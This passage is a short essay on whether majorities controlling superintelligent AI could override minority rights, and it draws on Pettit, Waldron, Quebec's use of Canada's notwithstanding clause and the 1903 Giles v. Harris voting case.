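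Even if people kept control of AI, a majority could use it to dominate everyone else. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, argues that once superintelligence exists, people will have civil liberties only if whoever controls it allows them. A minority under an elected government would be in the same position. Spreading AI widely would make everyone less dependent on the government, but Dickens warns that it would also increase the risk of catastrophe from competition, and would prefer a pause in developing the most advanced AI.

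Pettit answers that people should control government as equals, and that a majority that ignores a minority's objections is not treating its members as equals. Individual appeals and courts that can protect rights are supposed to prevent this. Waldron would reply that the judges then become the masters. As a compromise, Canada lets legislatures override certain constitutional rights for up to five years at a time, so that voters can remove the government before the override is renewed. In 2019 Quebec used this power for a law that bans many public employees, including teachers, from wearing religious symbols at work, and it renewed the override in 2024. A Muslim teacher who wears a headscarf had notice, reasons and an election between the two votes, but she still couldn't take a new teaching job without removing her headscarf.

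No procedure can fully protect a minority from a determined majority that controls the means of enforcement. In 1902 Jackson Giles sued on behalf of more than 5,000 Black citizens of Montgomery, Alabama, whom officials had refused to register as voters. The Supreme Court ruled against him the next year. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the white population meant to keep Black people from voting, adding names to a register would achieve nothing. He concluded that the remedy had to come from the state or from the political branches in Washington. Holmes could not have made that argument if a machine had carried out every court order, but the same machine could also have enforced Alabama's voting rules more thoroughly than the registrars did.
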